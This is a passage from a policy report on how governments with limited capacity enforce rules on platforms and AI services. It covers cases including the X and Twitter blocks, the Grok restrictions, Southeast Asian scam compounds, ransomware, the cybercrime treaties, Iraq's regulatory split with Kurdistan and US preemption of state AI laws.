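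About 22 million Brazilians used X. Bluesky, a rival network, gained more than two million users within days and said most came from Brazil. Moraes also threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who reached X through a VPN. The satellite internet provider Starlink, another Musk company, first refused to block X but complied two days later, after the telecom regulator warned that it could lose its licence. A regulator cannot use this threat against unlicensed satellite terminals, like those at scam compounds in Myanmar.

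On 18 September, X became available again to many Brazilians despite the block. It had started routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which serves a large share of the world's websites, and network operators could not block the new addresses without cutting off banks and other services. The block worked again only after Cloudflare agreed to separate X's traffic from that of its other customers.

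X then named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines, and the court let it return on 8 October. Brazil got much better compliance from X than Nigeria got from Meta, but Brazil is one of X's largest markets, and the court had also frozen Starlink's local bank accounts.

Nigeria suspended Twitter (now X) for 222 days, from 5 June 2021 to 13 January 2022. The suspension began days after Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists. The review site Top10VPN measured a rise of about 1,400% in demand for VPNs, and those who kept posting included well-known politicians and pastors. When the government lifted the suspension, it announced that Twitter had agreed to register in Nigeria, appoint a representative and pay local taxes.

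The most widely quoted estimate of the economic damage from cutting off Twitter in Nigeria came from a calculator run by NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access. It put the cost at about $250,000 an hour, or $1.3 billion over the whole period. But the calculator works from national statistics such as the size of the economy, and nobody had measured the lost sales. Nigeria's economy grew by about 4% year on year in both of the last two quarters of 2021, so the loss does not stand out in the national figures, though it could still have been severe for traders who found their customers on Twitter.

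Italy provides better evidence about AI services. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for ways around the restriction rose. The disruption was therefore brief, at least for people skilled enough to find another route. Models are far more useful to programmers now than in 2023, so a block today could disrupt their work more, though users also have more rival models to turn to.

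### Services that a block does not reach

Even a block that works stops harmless uses along with harmful ones. Operators can see which site a customer is visiting, but encryption hides what the customer does there. To stop Grok from undressing people in images, the three governments therefore also had to block its help with homework and code. Malaysia's minister stressed that the restriction covered only Grok, not X (Bernama (2026)), but operators can't easily separate the two because Grok also runs inside X. In the Philippines, BitPinas reported that Grok was still available on X, but that some users of the X app got connection errors when they tried it. Apps that other developers have built on Grok have their own addresses, so operators would have to find and block each one separately.

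Operators cannot block a model that already runs on someone's own computer. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and use it without an internet connection. Image models that can produce sexual pictures of real people already circulate in this form. A government could block the sites that host them, but that would also cut off researchers and companies who use those sites for ordinary work, and copies already downloaded would still run.

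The credit-scoring tool is even less suited to network blocking. The lender's computers send each applicant's details to the provider's servers, which probably sit in a data centre that thousands of other businesses share. The regulator would have to know that the lender uses the tool and which addresses the lender's computers connect to. If the lender runs the software on its own machines, there is no traffic to the provider to block.

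The regulator has to act against this tool through the lender's licence instead, and can check the lender's contracts and invoices to see whether the tool is still in use. Hospitals and insurers usually hold licences too, but most employers do not, so this approach would not cover much of the hiring software that AI laws class as high-risk. It also assumes a company answers to a single licensor, but telecom operators in Iraq face rival regulators in Baghdad and the Kurdistan region.

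### Blocking as censorship

Human-rights groups object that the power used to stop Grok is also used to silence critics, and that weak courts will not prevent this. Malaysia's record supports this objection. In March 2026, six weeks after Grok returned, at least five internet providers blocked TanahMalaya.com, a site that collects data on land ownership, including that of places of worship. Sinar Project, a Malaysian digital-rights group, identified the block from network measurements and called on the MCMC to publish its blocking orders. The group's *iMAP State of Internet Censorship Report 2022* lists political criticism, news media and LGBT sites among the kinds of site blocked there. Measurements in OONI's *Malaysia blocked Grindr* suggest that providers received instructions to block the gay dating app in April 2024.

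When blocks are easy to evade, governments may also be tempted to target the tools people use to get around them. Brazil did this with its fines for VPN users. In July 2026 Malaysia moved against VPN misuse, although officials confirmed that ordinary, lawful use would remain legal (White, 2026, *Malaysia is cracking down on VPN misuse*). The people who most need a VPN to read a blocked news site are also the easiest for a government to accuse of misusing one.

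Indonesia justified its block on Grok by calling sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Nangoy, 2026). The MCMC called its own block "preventive and proportionate" while legal processes continued (Michigan Public, 2026). These defences are reasonable because the victims were identifiable people, including children, all three governments lifted their blocks within about three weeks, and Malaysia had warned the company twice.

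But the objection is to the power itself, not just this use of it. In July 2022, six months after Nigeria had restored access to Twitter, the regional court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled that the suspension had been unlawful and had violated freedom of expression. Court review came faster in Brazil, where a panel of five Supreme Court justices, including Moraes, upheld the suspension of X within three days. Critics there still objected that a single judge had led the investigation and issued the order, and that the fines for VPN users punished people who had done nothing else wrong.

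Prompt review by a judge helps only where judges can rule against the government. Two other safeguards depend less on the courts. The law can require the regulator to publish every blocking order with its reasons, and make each order lapse after 30 days unless the regulator publishes a new one. None of the three Grok blocks would have needed renewing under that limit. Nigeria would have had to justify its suspension of Twitter in public seven more times.

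## Cybercrime and offenders no local police will pursue

Meta, X and MTN all had a business to protect in the countries that regulated them. Fraudsters who steal from people abroad have no licence or legal market to lose, and they usually hide their names. If the police where they live leave them alone, the size of the penalty hardly matters, because they are very unlikely to face it. Cybercrime is therefore the hardest test of enforcement and the best guide to what a weak state can do about people who misuse AI.

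### The route of a cross-border case

Suppose a company in Ghana receives a forged email that seems to come from its supplier and pays the fraudster $80,000. The fraudster's email account is with a provider in California, and the money has gone to a bank in a third country.

The company has to notice the fraud and report it before the money moves on. Even domestic steps can be too slow. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of police and other agencies, describes banks that could detect suspicious transactions but needed a court order to freeze accounts, and getting one often took weeks or months.

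Email providers delete old log-in records, so the police must next ask for them to be preserved. Ghana and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, the older of two global cybercrime treaties. It requires a member to preserve such data for at least 60 days when another member asks. To read the preserved records, Ghana generally has to make a separate request for mutual legal assistance. That request goes from a detective to a prosecutor and a ministry in Accra, then to the US Department of Justice, an American prosecutor and a judge, who must find that it meets American legal standards. Any of them can send it back over a missing detail.

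The best-known figures on delay are old. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign request for evidence. A committee of the Budapest Convention's members found in 2014 that six to 24 months was normal, and that police abandoned many requests and the investigations behind them. There is little sign that the delays have shortened much since. In INTERPOL's latest survey, 89% of the African countries called cross-border cooperation the most significant barrier to successful investigations.

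The Californian records may show only that the fraudster connected through a computer in another country, where the police must start again. Three consecutive requests at ten months each would take two and a half years. By then a provider in the last country will probably have deleted its records, since nobody knew to ask for them. The Budapest Convention partly remedies this by requiring a member that finds a foreign provider in the chain to quickly disclose enough to identify it, so the police can send the next preservation request early.

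If the police identify a suspect, they need the authorities where he lives to arrest him. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and many states do not hand over their own citizens. Extradition can take years even when the suspect is in custody. Thai police arrested She Zhijiang, a Chinese businessman accused of running illegal online gambling, in August 2022, and Thailand handed him to China 39 months later.

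### Police with few investigators

INTERPOL surveyed 49 African countries, and 36 answered. Of those, 83% have a dedicated cybercrime statute, but only 17% have a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many units have fewer than ten. Nearly all (94%) reported too few tools for digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from phones and computers, and 78% reported inadequate budgets, equipment or specialist staff.

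In the previous edition, 90% of countries said their police or prosecutors needed significant improvement (INTERPOL 2025). Only 30% had a system for reporting incidents, and only 29% had a repository for digital evidence, according to ITEdgeNews' *Cybercrime surges in Africa*.

The agencies reported on themselves, and an agency that hopes for donor money has a reason to stress what it lacks. But the countries that did not answer may well be weaker than those that did, and in East Africa only 56% replied.

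Forces of this size benefit from working together. An INTERPOL operation across 16 African countries led to 651 arrests and recovered $4.3 million, according to a review for a UN research institute (Lucente, 2026, *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*). The police in those countries wanted to make the arrests, and INTERPOL gave them a way to do it together.

### Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

Scam compounds are guarded sites, some as large as towns, where workers pose online as lovers or investment advisers and persuade strangers to send money. Many of the workers are trafficking victims whom the operators lured with false job offers and hold by force.

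The best-documented site is Shwe Kokko, in Myanmar near the Thai border. In December 2016 She Zhijiang agreed to develop it with Saw Chit Thu, who led an ethnic Karen militia allied with Myanmar's military. She Zhijiang supplied the money and the militia supplied security, according to Myanmar Witness' *Shwe Kokko* (2026). After the military seized power in 2021, it reportedly let the project continue in return for the militia's support. The militia, now called the Karen National Army, still controls the area. The rebel Karen National Union holds other parts of Karen State and has also faced accusations of leasing land to scam operators.

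Cambodia's government controls its territory, and its police could enter any scam compound. Jacob Sims of Harvard University's Asia Center told the broadcaster DW that many members of the ruling elite have protected the scam industry for years. DW reports that the government has long denied that senior officials are complicit.

Estimates of the money involved measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Area | Year |
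|---|---|---|---|
| $18–37 billion | Victims' losses | East and Southeast Asia | 2023 |
| $63.9 billion | Scammers' revenue | World | 2023 |
| $88.3–114.1 billion | Victims' losses | East and Southeast Asia, Australia, New Zealand | 2025 |

Both loss estimates come from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the earlier in UNODC (2024) and the later in its July 2026 report, which Koroleva (2026) summarises in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*. The later estimate adds two rich countries, which explains some of the increase, so the two figures do not show that losses tripled. In February 2026 the UN human rights office cited a figure of about $64 billion a year worldwide, $43.8 billion of it earned in the Mekong region by at least 300,000 workers. The $64 billion is probably the 2023 estimate again, which USCC's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast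 Asia* (2025) attributes to a working group of the United States Institute of Peace.

### Raids and demolitions

Myanmar's military raided KK Park, another large compound, in October 2025. The government later announced that it had demolished 413 buildings there. *Myanmar Declares a ‘Zero Tolerance’ Policy for Cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reports that analysts who examined images of the first wave of demolitions found 31 structures flattened and at least 78 partly damaged. About 1,500 workers, out of tens of thousands, reached Thailand through official channels. One woman told Kinetz that her employer had moved dozens of staff and their computers to a nearby compound to restart a gold-investment scam aimed at older American men. *Myanmar’s border raid and the scam war* (2025), a commentary in The Jakarta Post, describes the raid as a battlefield gain that the military presented as crime control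 shortly before a regional summit.

At Shwe Kokko, the military marked 77 of 322 illegal buildings for demolition and finished demolishing them in July 2026. It had help from the Karen National Army, the militia that had provided the compound's security since 2016. Myanmar Witness, a group that checks footage against satellite images, could not verify ten of the demolitions the state had reported, and found that officials had published pictures edited with AI.

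The Karen National Union, a rebel group, raided a compound called Shunda Park in November 2025 and gave the phones, bank cards and computers it collected to Thai investigators. Myanmar's state television, by contrast, showed the recognised army's footage of a steamroller crushing computers, though the state newspaper insisted that officials had collected all the evidence first. Investigators trying to find a compound's owners need its computers far more than an empty site.

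### Power, satellites and money

In February 2025, Thailand cut off the electricity it supplied to parts of the Myanmar borderland. Large parts of Myawaddy, the main border town, had already had no mains supply since fighting damaged a substation in December 2023, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Final crackdown*, and people there relied on solar panels and other sources. Satellite images later showed new construction at 14 of 21 known compounds around the town, some with solar panels. The cut probably hurt ordinary residents more than the compound operators, who could afford their own supply.

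SpaceX, which runs Starlink, remotely disabled more than 2,500 terminals in Myanmar in October 2025 (BNI's *Myanmar Witness releases report on KK Park scam centre raid*). Weeks later, workers at two compounds told Kinetz that they were still online through Starlink, and that at one of them three terminals had stopped working but a fourth still worked.

Britain, the European Union and the United States imposed sanctions on the commander Saw Chit Thu between December 2023 and May 2025. Shwe Kokko kept growing, covering eight or nine square kilometres by early 2026. Sanctions freeze assets in the countries that impose them and deter banks elsewhere, so they do little to a commander whose income is rent from the compound next door. She Zhijiang's arrest did not close the site either, because another manager appears to have taken over.

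Seizing money had a larger effect in Cambodia. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, one of the country's biggest conglomerates. American courts had no reach over the compounds in Cambodia, so prosecutors moved to seize assets that were within reach, about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, linked to the group's founder, Chen Zhi. Chen had advised two Cambodian prime ministers, but Cambodia arrested him the following January and sent him to China. Michigan Public reports that the fall of the tycoons quickly emptied their compounds, one of which had room for 20,000 workers.

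### Where the operations went

Cambodia announced in August 2026 that no online scam compounds remained. On 22 September, after another operation against scam centres, journalists tried out AI image-manipulation software at Phnom Penh's police headquarters. Amnesty International had counted 86 compounds in April, up from 53 a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*, 2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of them (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). The count may overstate the growth, because large sites were splitting into smaller ones.

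In the Associated Press's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026), a UN analyst said of scam compounds, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." He added that scammers had moved into villas, where the Cambodian police would find them harder to catch. A map in ISP-Myanmar's *Kyar Phyant Scam Continues Their Operations* (2026) shows that many scammers in Myanmar went to nearby villages under the same armed groups. An officer who travelled with one convoy of scam bosses told Frontier Myanmar that militia cars guarded it and military checkpoints let it through without inspection. The industry had also moved earlier, with many compounds coming to Myawaddy only after a 2023 rebel offensive in northern Myanmar, according to C4ADS (2025).

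Other scammers went abroad. Le (2026) reports in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* that in October 2026 Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese person over romance scams run from a rented hotel with equipment brought from Cambodia. The group had avoided hiring or targeting Vietnamese people to avoid attracting the police. It had taken nearly $2 million from victims in countries such as Japan, India and the United States.

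An anti-scam investigator told Le that starting a 15-person operation in Vietnam costs less than $4,000, because criminals sell each other scripts, victim data and money laundering as services. At that rate, equipping 89 people would cost about $24,000, roughly 1% of what the hotel group took, so confiscating such a group's computers does not make the crime unprofitable.

The crackdown also left workers with few ways to earn a living. Cambodia fines foreigners $10 for each day they overstay a visa, or $3,650 after a year, and scam bosses are recruiting people who cannot pay to go home. Waiving the fines and paying for flights would probably slow the industry's recovery at low cost.

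### Ransomware and a state that could act

Ransomware groups break into organisations' computers, lock the files and demand payment. Many of the largest groups have worked from Russia, whose police and security services are far better equipped than those in INTERPOL's survey. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. The groups also generally leave Russian organisations alone, so the local police receive few complaints.

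In May 2021 one such group forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin about it that summer. In January 2022 Russia's security service raided 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of REvil, another ransomware group, saying it had acted at American request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and cooperation collapsed. Russian courts eventually convicted several of the men, mainly of payment card offences, and released some for time already served.

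The raids showed that Russia could find these people when its government wanted to, so better laboratories or training would make no difference there. Such support would help a cybercrime unit with eight investigators whose government wants the cases solved. Cambodia looks more like Russia, since its compounds emptied fastest after foreign governments went after the owners' money. Myanmar lacks both control and will, because its army cannot easily enter the militia's land without consent and relies on the militia in a civil war.

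Foreign police have still hurt the ransomware groups. American investigators seized bitcoin worth about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million ransom that Colonial paid. In 2024 British police and their partners took over the servers of LockBit, then among the most active groups. They named its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, who is still at large. Israel arrested a man accused of writing LockBit's software and sent him to the United States in March 2025. According to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, partly because more victims refused to pay. But other groups soon recruited the criminals who had worked with LockBit.

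### Two cybercrime conventions

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, drew up the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001 and opened it to countries outside Europe. The Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 members as of 2 June 2026. Members must criminalise acts such as breaking into computers and computer fraud, give their police powers to preserve and search data, and run a contact point that answers other members day and night. A member that refuses to extradite its own citizen must, if asked, put the case to its own prosecutors. But members can refuse to help with a political offence, or where they think helping would harm their sovereignty or security. Russia never joined. INTERPOL counts 13 African members of the convention and finds that they apply the duties to cooperate unevenly.

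The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, imposes many of the same duties but has a wider scope. Members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime had nothing to do with computers.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime will not enter into force until 90 days after its 40th ratification (Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). By 20 October 2026 it had 95 signatories, including the European Union, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Russia and Cambodia had signed, while the United States and Myanmar had not. All three ratifying states opted out of the clause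 that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, object mainly to the four-year threshold. Some governments punish criticism of the ruler or same-sex relationships with sentences that long, and they could ask other members for a suspect's messages. The convention's defenders point out that one article rules out any interpretation permitting the suppression of human rights, and that members may refuse a request if the act is not a crime under their own law. But refusal is optional, so it gives little protection to a dissident whose data is held in a country that shares his government's views.

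Myanmar's new anti-scam law shows why critics worry about vague cybercrime powers. Parliament approved it in July 2026, two days after the Shwe Kokko demolitions ended. The law provides for monitoring of the web and bank activity, and the group Human Rights Myanmar calls it "a repressive tool of military control".

The UN convention could eventually give the Ghanaian detective contact points in more countries. It would help much less against a government that protects offenders. Russia, for example, could ratify it and still refuse individual requests on security grounds.

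### Criminals who use AI

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It said attacks had become cheaper largely because of widely available hacking software, used with cheap open models or with access that resellers sell illegally (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new. Three weeks earlier, British officials had warned that such a rise was coming but said experts had not yet seen one (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

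Figures on the scale of the problem are much weaker. INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI enabled 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa. That figure is the sum of two survey answers, 47% for "occasionally" and 8% for "frequently", so it seems to be the share of countries that see AI in their cases at least occasionally. A country where one fraud in 50 involved a cloned voice might have answered "occasionally". Lucente finds no systematic evidence anywhere of how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them.

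A risk-based AI law adds little against such people directly. The manager of a scam compound will not classify his system or file test records, and he already faces prison for fraud. The law can reach him only through companies whose services he uses, as SpaceX's action did. A company that hosts a model can notice an account that writes thousands of love letters to strangers and close it. If he buys access through a reseller, the company sees only the reseller's account, and the reseller can open another if the company closes it. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer needs no account, so no company can cut him off this way.

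Small states will also have trouble getting hosting companies to cooperate. African police told INTERPOL that they lack clear legal channels for requesting data even from Meta and TikTok, which have millions of users in their countries. An AI law that makes foreign providers appoint a local representative could also require that person to take urgent police requests to preserve records. This would save the police the first few weeks of delay, but they would still have to make a formal request for the contents.

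AI can replace a scammer's translators and scriptwriters, but the victim's money still has to pass through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. The police can act there whichever AI model the criminal used. A rule that let banks hold a suspicious transfer for three days, with a judge reviewing any longer freeze, would probably save the Ghanaian company more money than a new offence of AI-assisted fraud. It would work without help from abroad if the company reported the fraud before the money left the country.

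## Two governments with a claim to the same rule

A telecom operator in the Kurdistan Region of northern Iraq can receive orders from both a federal regulator in Baghdad and a regional ministry in Erbil, the region's capital. MTN faced one regulator in Nigeria and paid, whereas Baghdad has spent three years trying to collect from an operator backed by the regional government. A dispute over who may regulate has also unsettled AI rules in the United States, which has far more lawyers and inspectors than Iraq.

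### Four ways to divide a power

Under exclusive power, only one level of government may regulate a subject. Companies know whom to obey, but if that government does nothing, no other can step in. The two levels may also disagree about what the subject covers. Few constitutions mention AI, so a rule on credit scoring could count as banking, consumer protection or telecoms, which may belong to different levels of government.

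Where both levels share a power, a company can face conflicting orders. One office might tell the credit-scoring company to keep its applicants' data as evidence while the other tells it to delete them. A complaint can also go unhandled if each office assumes the other is dealing with it. Sharing also wastes scarce staff time. In the invented workload, an authority of ten officers had 8,000 hours a year free for inspections. Two rival offices of five, each dealing with the same disputes and incident reports, would have only 4,000 between them.

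Preemption removes the overlap by letting national law override regional law. A national legislature can do this expressly, or a court can infer it when a company could not obey both laws. The risk is that the national government removes a protection without replacing it. In 2004 the federal regulator of America's national banks declared that most state laws against predatory lending did not apply to those banks. Congress narrowed the regulator's power to override state law in 2010, after the mortgage crisis, though many of the worst loans had come from lenders that the 2004 decision did not cover.

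Governments can also appoint a lead regulator to handle a case for all of them. Companies may then choose their regulator by choosing where to put their office, as many did with Ireland under the EU's data protection law. The EU's AI Act mostly avoids this by dividing the work by subject. The EU's AI Office handles general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other systems.

### What Iraq's constitution leaves open

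Article 1 of Iraq's constitution, available in English in the Constitute Project's *Iraq 2005* (2005), defines the country as "a single federal, independent and fully sovereign state". Article 110 lists the powers that belong only to Baghdad, among them national security, monetary policy, commerce across regional boundaries and policy on broadcast frequencies. The list does not include the internet, personal data or AI, and Article 115 leaves all unlisted powers to the regions and provinces. If a regional law contradicts a federal one on an unlisted subject, Article 121 lets the region change how the federal law applies on its territory, which is roughly the reverse of preemption.

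The Kurdistan Region has more than six million people and its own parliament, courts and armed forces. The Federal Supreme Court in Baghdad is responsible for settling the region's disputes with the federal government, but the region does not always accept its rulings. When the court struck down the region's oil and gas law in February 2022, the region's judicial council replied that the court had never been set up as the constitution requires and that the law therefore remained in force. *The future of cyber law in Iraq and the KRG*, an opinion article from Kurdistan24, describes a continuing legal debate over whether regional laws prevail over the court's decisions.

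Iraq's federal Communications and Media Commission is responsible for telecoms and media. The American-led occupation created it in 2004 through Order 65, and the constitution attaches it to the federal parliament. Its platform rules are the nearest thing Iraq has to an AI law. The *Framework Regulations for Digital Platforms and Services*, in force since 17 February 2025, place any platform with users in Iraq under the commission, including AI platforms, wherever the company is. The regulations never mention the Kurdistan Region.

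Much of the content is also missing. The commission promises to issue an AI regulation and a personal data protection law, and to set the size of its fines, all "in due time". It can't pass a law itself, so the data protection law depends on a parliament that has struggled with a similar bill. Iraq's presidency proposed a cybercrime law in 2011. Parliament dropped it in February 2013 after objections that it threatened free speech and fair trials, according to Jawad and Omar (2017), two lawyers at a Middle Eastern firm. Kurdistan24 reports that later drafts have also failed, so prosecutors still rely on a penal code from 1969.

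The region passed its own law, Law No. 6 of 2008, without waiting for Baghdad. It punishes the misuse of telecommunications devices, and prosecutors use it against online blackmail and defamation, though Kurdistan24 calls it outdated. The region has no general data protection law either, so a borrower in Erbil who suspects that a lender's software misused her data has no regional or federal data protection authority to complain to.

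### The dispute over Korek's licence

Korek Telecom is based in Erbil, and its chairman, Sirwan Barzani, belongs to the family that leads the region's largest party, but the company needs a federal licence. In 2021 the commission said its inspectors had found Korek running a 4G network without approval, according to Shafaq News' *The Communications Commission to take legal measures against Korek Telecom* (2021).

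The larger dispute is about money. In late 2023 the commission cut Korek's internet service outside the Kurdistan Region and blocked calls between Korek and its competitors across Iraq, according to the Erbil broadcaster Rudaw. The region's ministry of transport and communications sided with Korek against the regulator, calling the decision "unjust" and appealing to the prime minister and the courts, according to 964media's *Kurdistan ministry criticizes decision to halt Korek Telecom services*.

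In February 2025 the commission ordered the companies that connect Korek to the wider internet to cut it off, according to the Internet Society (2025). Barzani called the move political and said it would not affect subscribers inside the region (Rudaw). The two sides reached a settlement that September. The commission cancelled the settlement in June 2026, ordered Korek to stop operating altogether and said it would pursue the company's assets to recover part of a debt that Rudaw puts at about $1.5 billion.

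Korek asked a court in Baghdad to block the commission's measures, and the court refused in August (Rudaw). That month Korek said that the commission lacked the authority to enforce the suspension and that the company had an agreement with "higher authorities" (The New Region, *Korek says Iraq’s comms regulator lacks authority to suspend operations* (2026)). It also called on Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi to intervene (Rudaw (2026)).

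The commission was therefore still trying to shut Korek down two months after ordering it to close, and still chasing the debt more than two and a half years after its first sanctions. Nigeria settled with MTN eight months after the fine and received the last instalment within three years of the settlement. Both regulators used a licence as leverage over a company that could not move its masts. But Nigeria could have sent officials to any MTN exchange in the country, whereas Baghdad would need Erbil's cooperation to switch off Korek's equipment in the Kurdistan Region. Baghdad could cut Korek off from other networks, but this hit customers hard because for a time they could not call people on those networks.

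### Three blocks of Telegram

Baghdad has blocked the messaging app Telegram at least three times since 2023. The blocks are a rough test of whether its orders take effect in the region.

| Block | Federal Iraq | Kurdistan Region |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | No access for ten days | App still worked |
| April 2026 | No access in most provinces | App still worked |
| November 2026 | No access | Regional ministry passed the order to internet providers |

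In 2023 Iraq's federal communications ministry could not say whether its order suspending Telegram covered the Kurdistan region. 964media's *Iraq suspends Telegram nationwide, uncertainty remains for Kurdistan region* quotes a regional spokesman who said the app now worked only there. The Internet Society found the block on every Iraqi network except Kurdistan Net. Both accounts can be right if operators with customers in both areas blocked the app only in federal Iraq. In April 2026 Telegram again failed in Iraqi cities but not in Kurdistan, according to Shafaq News' *Telegram outage hits Iraqi cities as Kurdistan remains unaffected* (2026).

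Erbil responded differently to the third block. *Telegram Access Suspended in Iraq* (Lee, 2026) reported on 19 November that the commission had ordered the block under Order 65, on the prime minister's instructions. By 22 November the region's transport ministry had forwarded the decision to local internet providers, and Telegram had 30 days to respond (Haberler, *Telegram'a 30 gün veren Irak'ın geçici kapatma kararı IKBY'de sağlayıcılara iletildi*, 2026). It is unclear whether the providers then blocked the app. The legal grounds do not explain Erbil's change of course, because the federal government had also justified the 2023 block on national security grounds.

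The region can give orders to its internet providers. It orders its own internet shutdowns during school exams, and the four networks affected serve the vast majority of its people, according to the Internet Society (2026). Rudaw's *KRG issues ultimatum to internet providers over illegal beIN SPORTS streaming* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the region gave providers a month to stop carrying pirated sports channels. An operator in Erbil might reasonably see the regional ministry as the authority it has to obey.

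Telegram made promises to Baghdad after both earlier blocks, even though its users in the region had kept their access. After the April 2026 block it promised to meet conditions on content and user protection, according to 964media's *Iraq restores Telegram after platform pledges compliance with legal requirements*. Iraq has about 47 million people, so even without the region Baghdad could cut a company off from roughly six-sevenths of the population. The region's continued access therefore hardly weakened Baghdad's bargaining position. It matters much more for protecting people, because if the app was dangerous, six million people were still exposed to it.

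### An AI rule made in Baghdad

Suppose the commission publishes its promised AI regulation and copies the EU's duties for credit scoring, so the foreign company's tool must be tested for discrimination. A lender in Baghdad and another in Erbil both use the tool.

The rule clearly covers the Baghdad lender. A lawyer for the Erbil lender would point out that Article 110, which lists the exclusive federal powers, does not mention AI, so the region may regulate it. The federal side could answer that lending falls under monetary policy and the central bank, which are both on the list. That argument is reasonable for banks but would not help with hiring software. The federal claim over exam scoring would be weaker still, because education is a shared power and Article 115 gives regional law priority in disputes over shared powers. Baghdad would have a better claim over the Erbil lender if the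 central bank, rather than the telecom regulator, wrote the rule.

Detection and proof would be difficult even in Baghdad. Under the platform rules, an Iraqi AI company must submit audited accounts to get a ten-year licence, then file annual reports and accept periodic audits. A foreign company only has to notify the commission, giving basic information, a contact person and confirmation that it complies. The commission would therefore know much more about a Baghdad start-up than about the Californian company that most lenders use. The rules exempt start-ups with up to 5,000 users if the commission approves, but one that outgrows the limit has an obvious reason to register abroad. The commission can demand more from a foreign platform whose user base grows, but it would first have to notice the growth.

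It is also doubtful that the tool counts as an AI platform. The commission defines AI platforms as tools and frameworks for designing, deploying and overseeing AI models, a definition that fits a developer's toolkit better than a finished credit score. The provider might instead be a financial technology platform, which has to register if it is foreign. A company could choose whichever category suited it until someone objected.

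If the commission proved a breach, it could warn the provider and perhaps suspend the service, but it has not yet set its fines. An order to the Erbil lender to stop using the tool would probably end up in two court systems. Even if Baghdad won in its own courts, it would need the region's officials to check that the lender had obeyed, and the Telegram blocks suggest those officials cooperate only when their government agrees with the order.

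The easiest fix is to get that agreement first. The commission could draft the rule with the regional ministry, and both could publish it on the same day, each under its own powers. The region would then enforce its own order, without either side having to win the argument about Article 110. Erbil would want something in return, possibly a share of the fees or a say in which systems count as high-risk, and it could still stop cooperating during the next dispute over oil or the budget.

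### Pressure from Washington on the states

American states may regulate anything that the constitution does not reserve to the federal government, but a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress has passed no general AI law, so there is little federal law to override state AI rules. President Trump has nevertheless tried to restrain the states through Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which he signed on 11 December 2025.

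An executive order binds federal agencies but does not directly bind states, so this one relies on threats. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws and threatened to restrict federal grants, including money for broadband. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House said it would spare laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. By June there was no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state or filed its own lawsuit, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

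Colorado had the most to lose because in May 2024 it had become the first state to pass a broad risk-based AI law. The law would have required companies that built or used AI to help decide on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the AI would also have had to assess its impact every year. The governor signed the law but publicly expressed reservations, and legislators then delayed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect or any court had ruled on the suits against it, they replaced it with one based mainly on notice to the people affected. The new law uses existing civil rights laws as the standard for bias, according to Tech Policy Press.

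The federal government kept attacking Colorado's act. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, published the policy statement that Trump's order had demanded, almost four months late. The FTC (2026) argues that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. It adds that Colorado's act appears to coerce companies into doing so, and that federal rules override such a state law wherever the two conflict, even if Congress has not expressly said so. Sequeira (2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed its landmark rules by then. PPC Land (2026) reads the statement as an attack on the revised act.

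The legal argument looks weak. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that wrote to the FTC before the proposal appeared, points out that the relevant section of the FTC Act does not expressly preempt any state law, and that courts let state consumer laws stand unless it is impossible to obey both state and federal law. Here a company could usually obey both. If a lender adjusts its credit scores to avoid discrimination and tells applicants so, it doesn't seem to have deceived anyone. The privacy group EPIC (2026) adds that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

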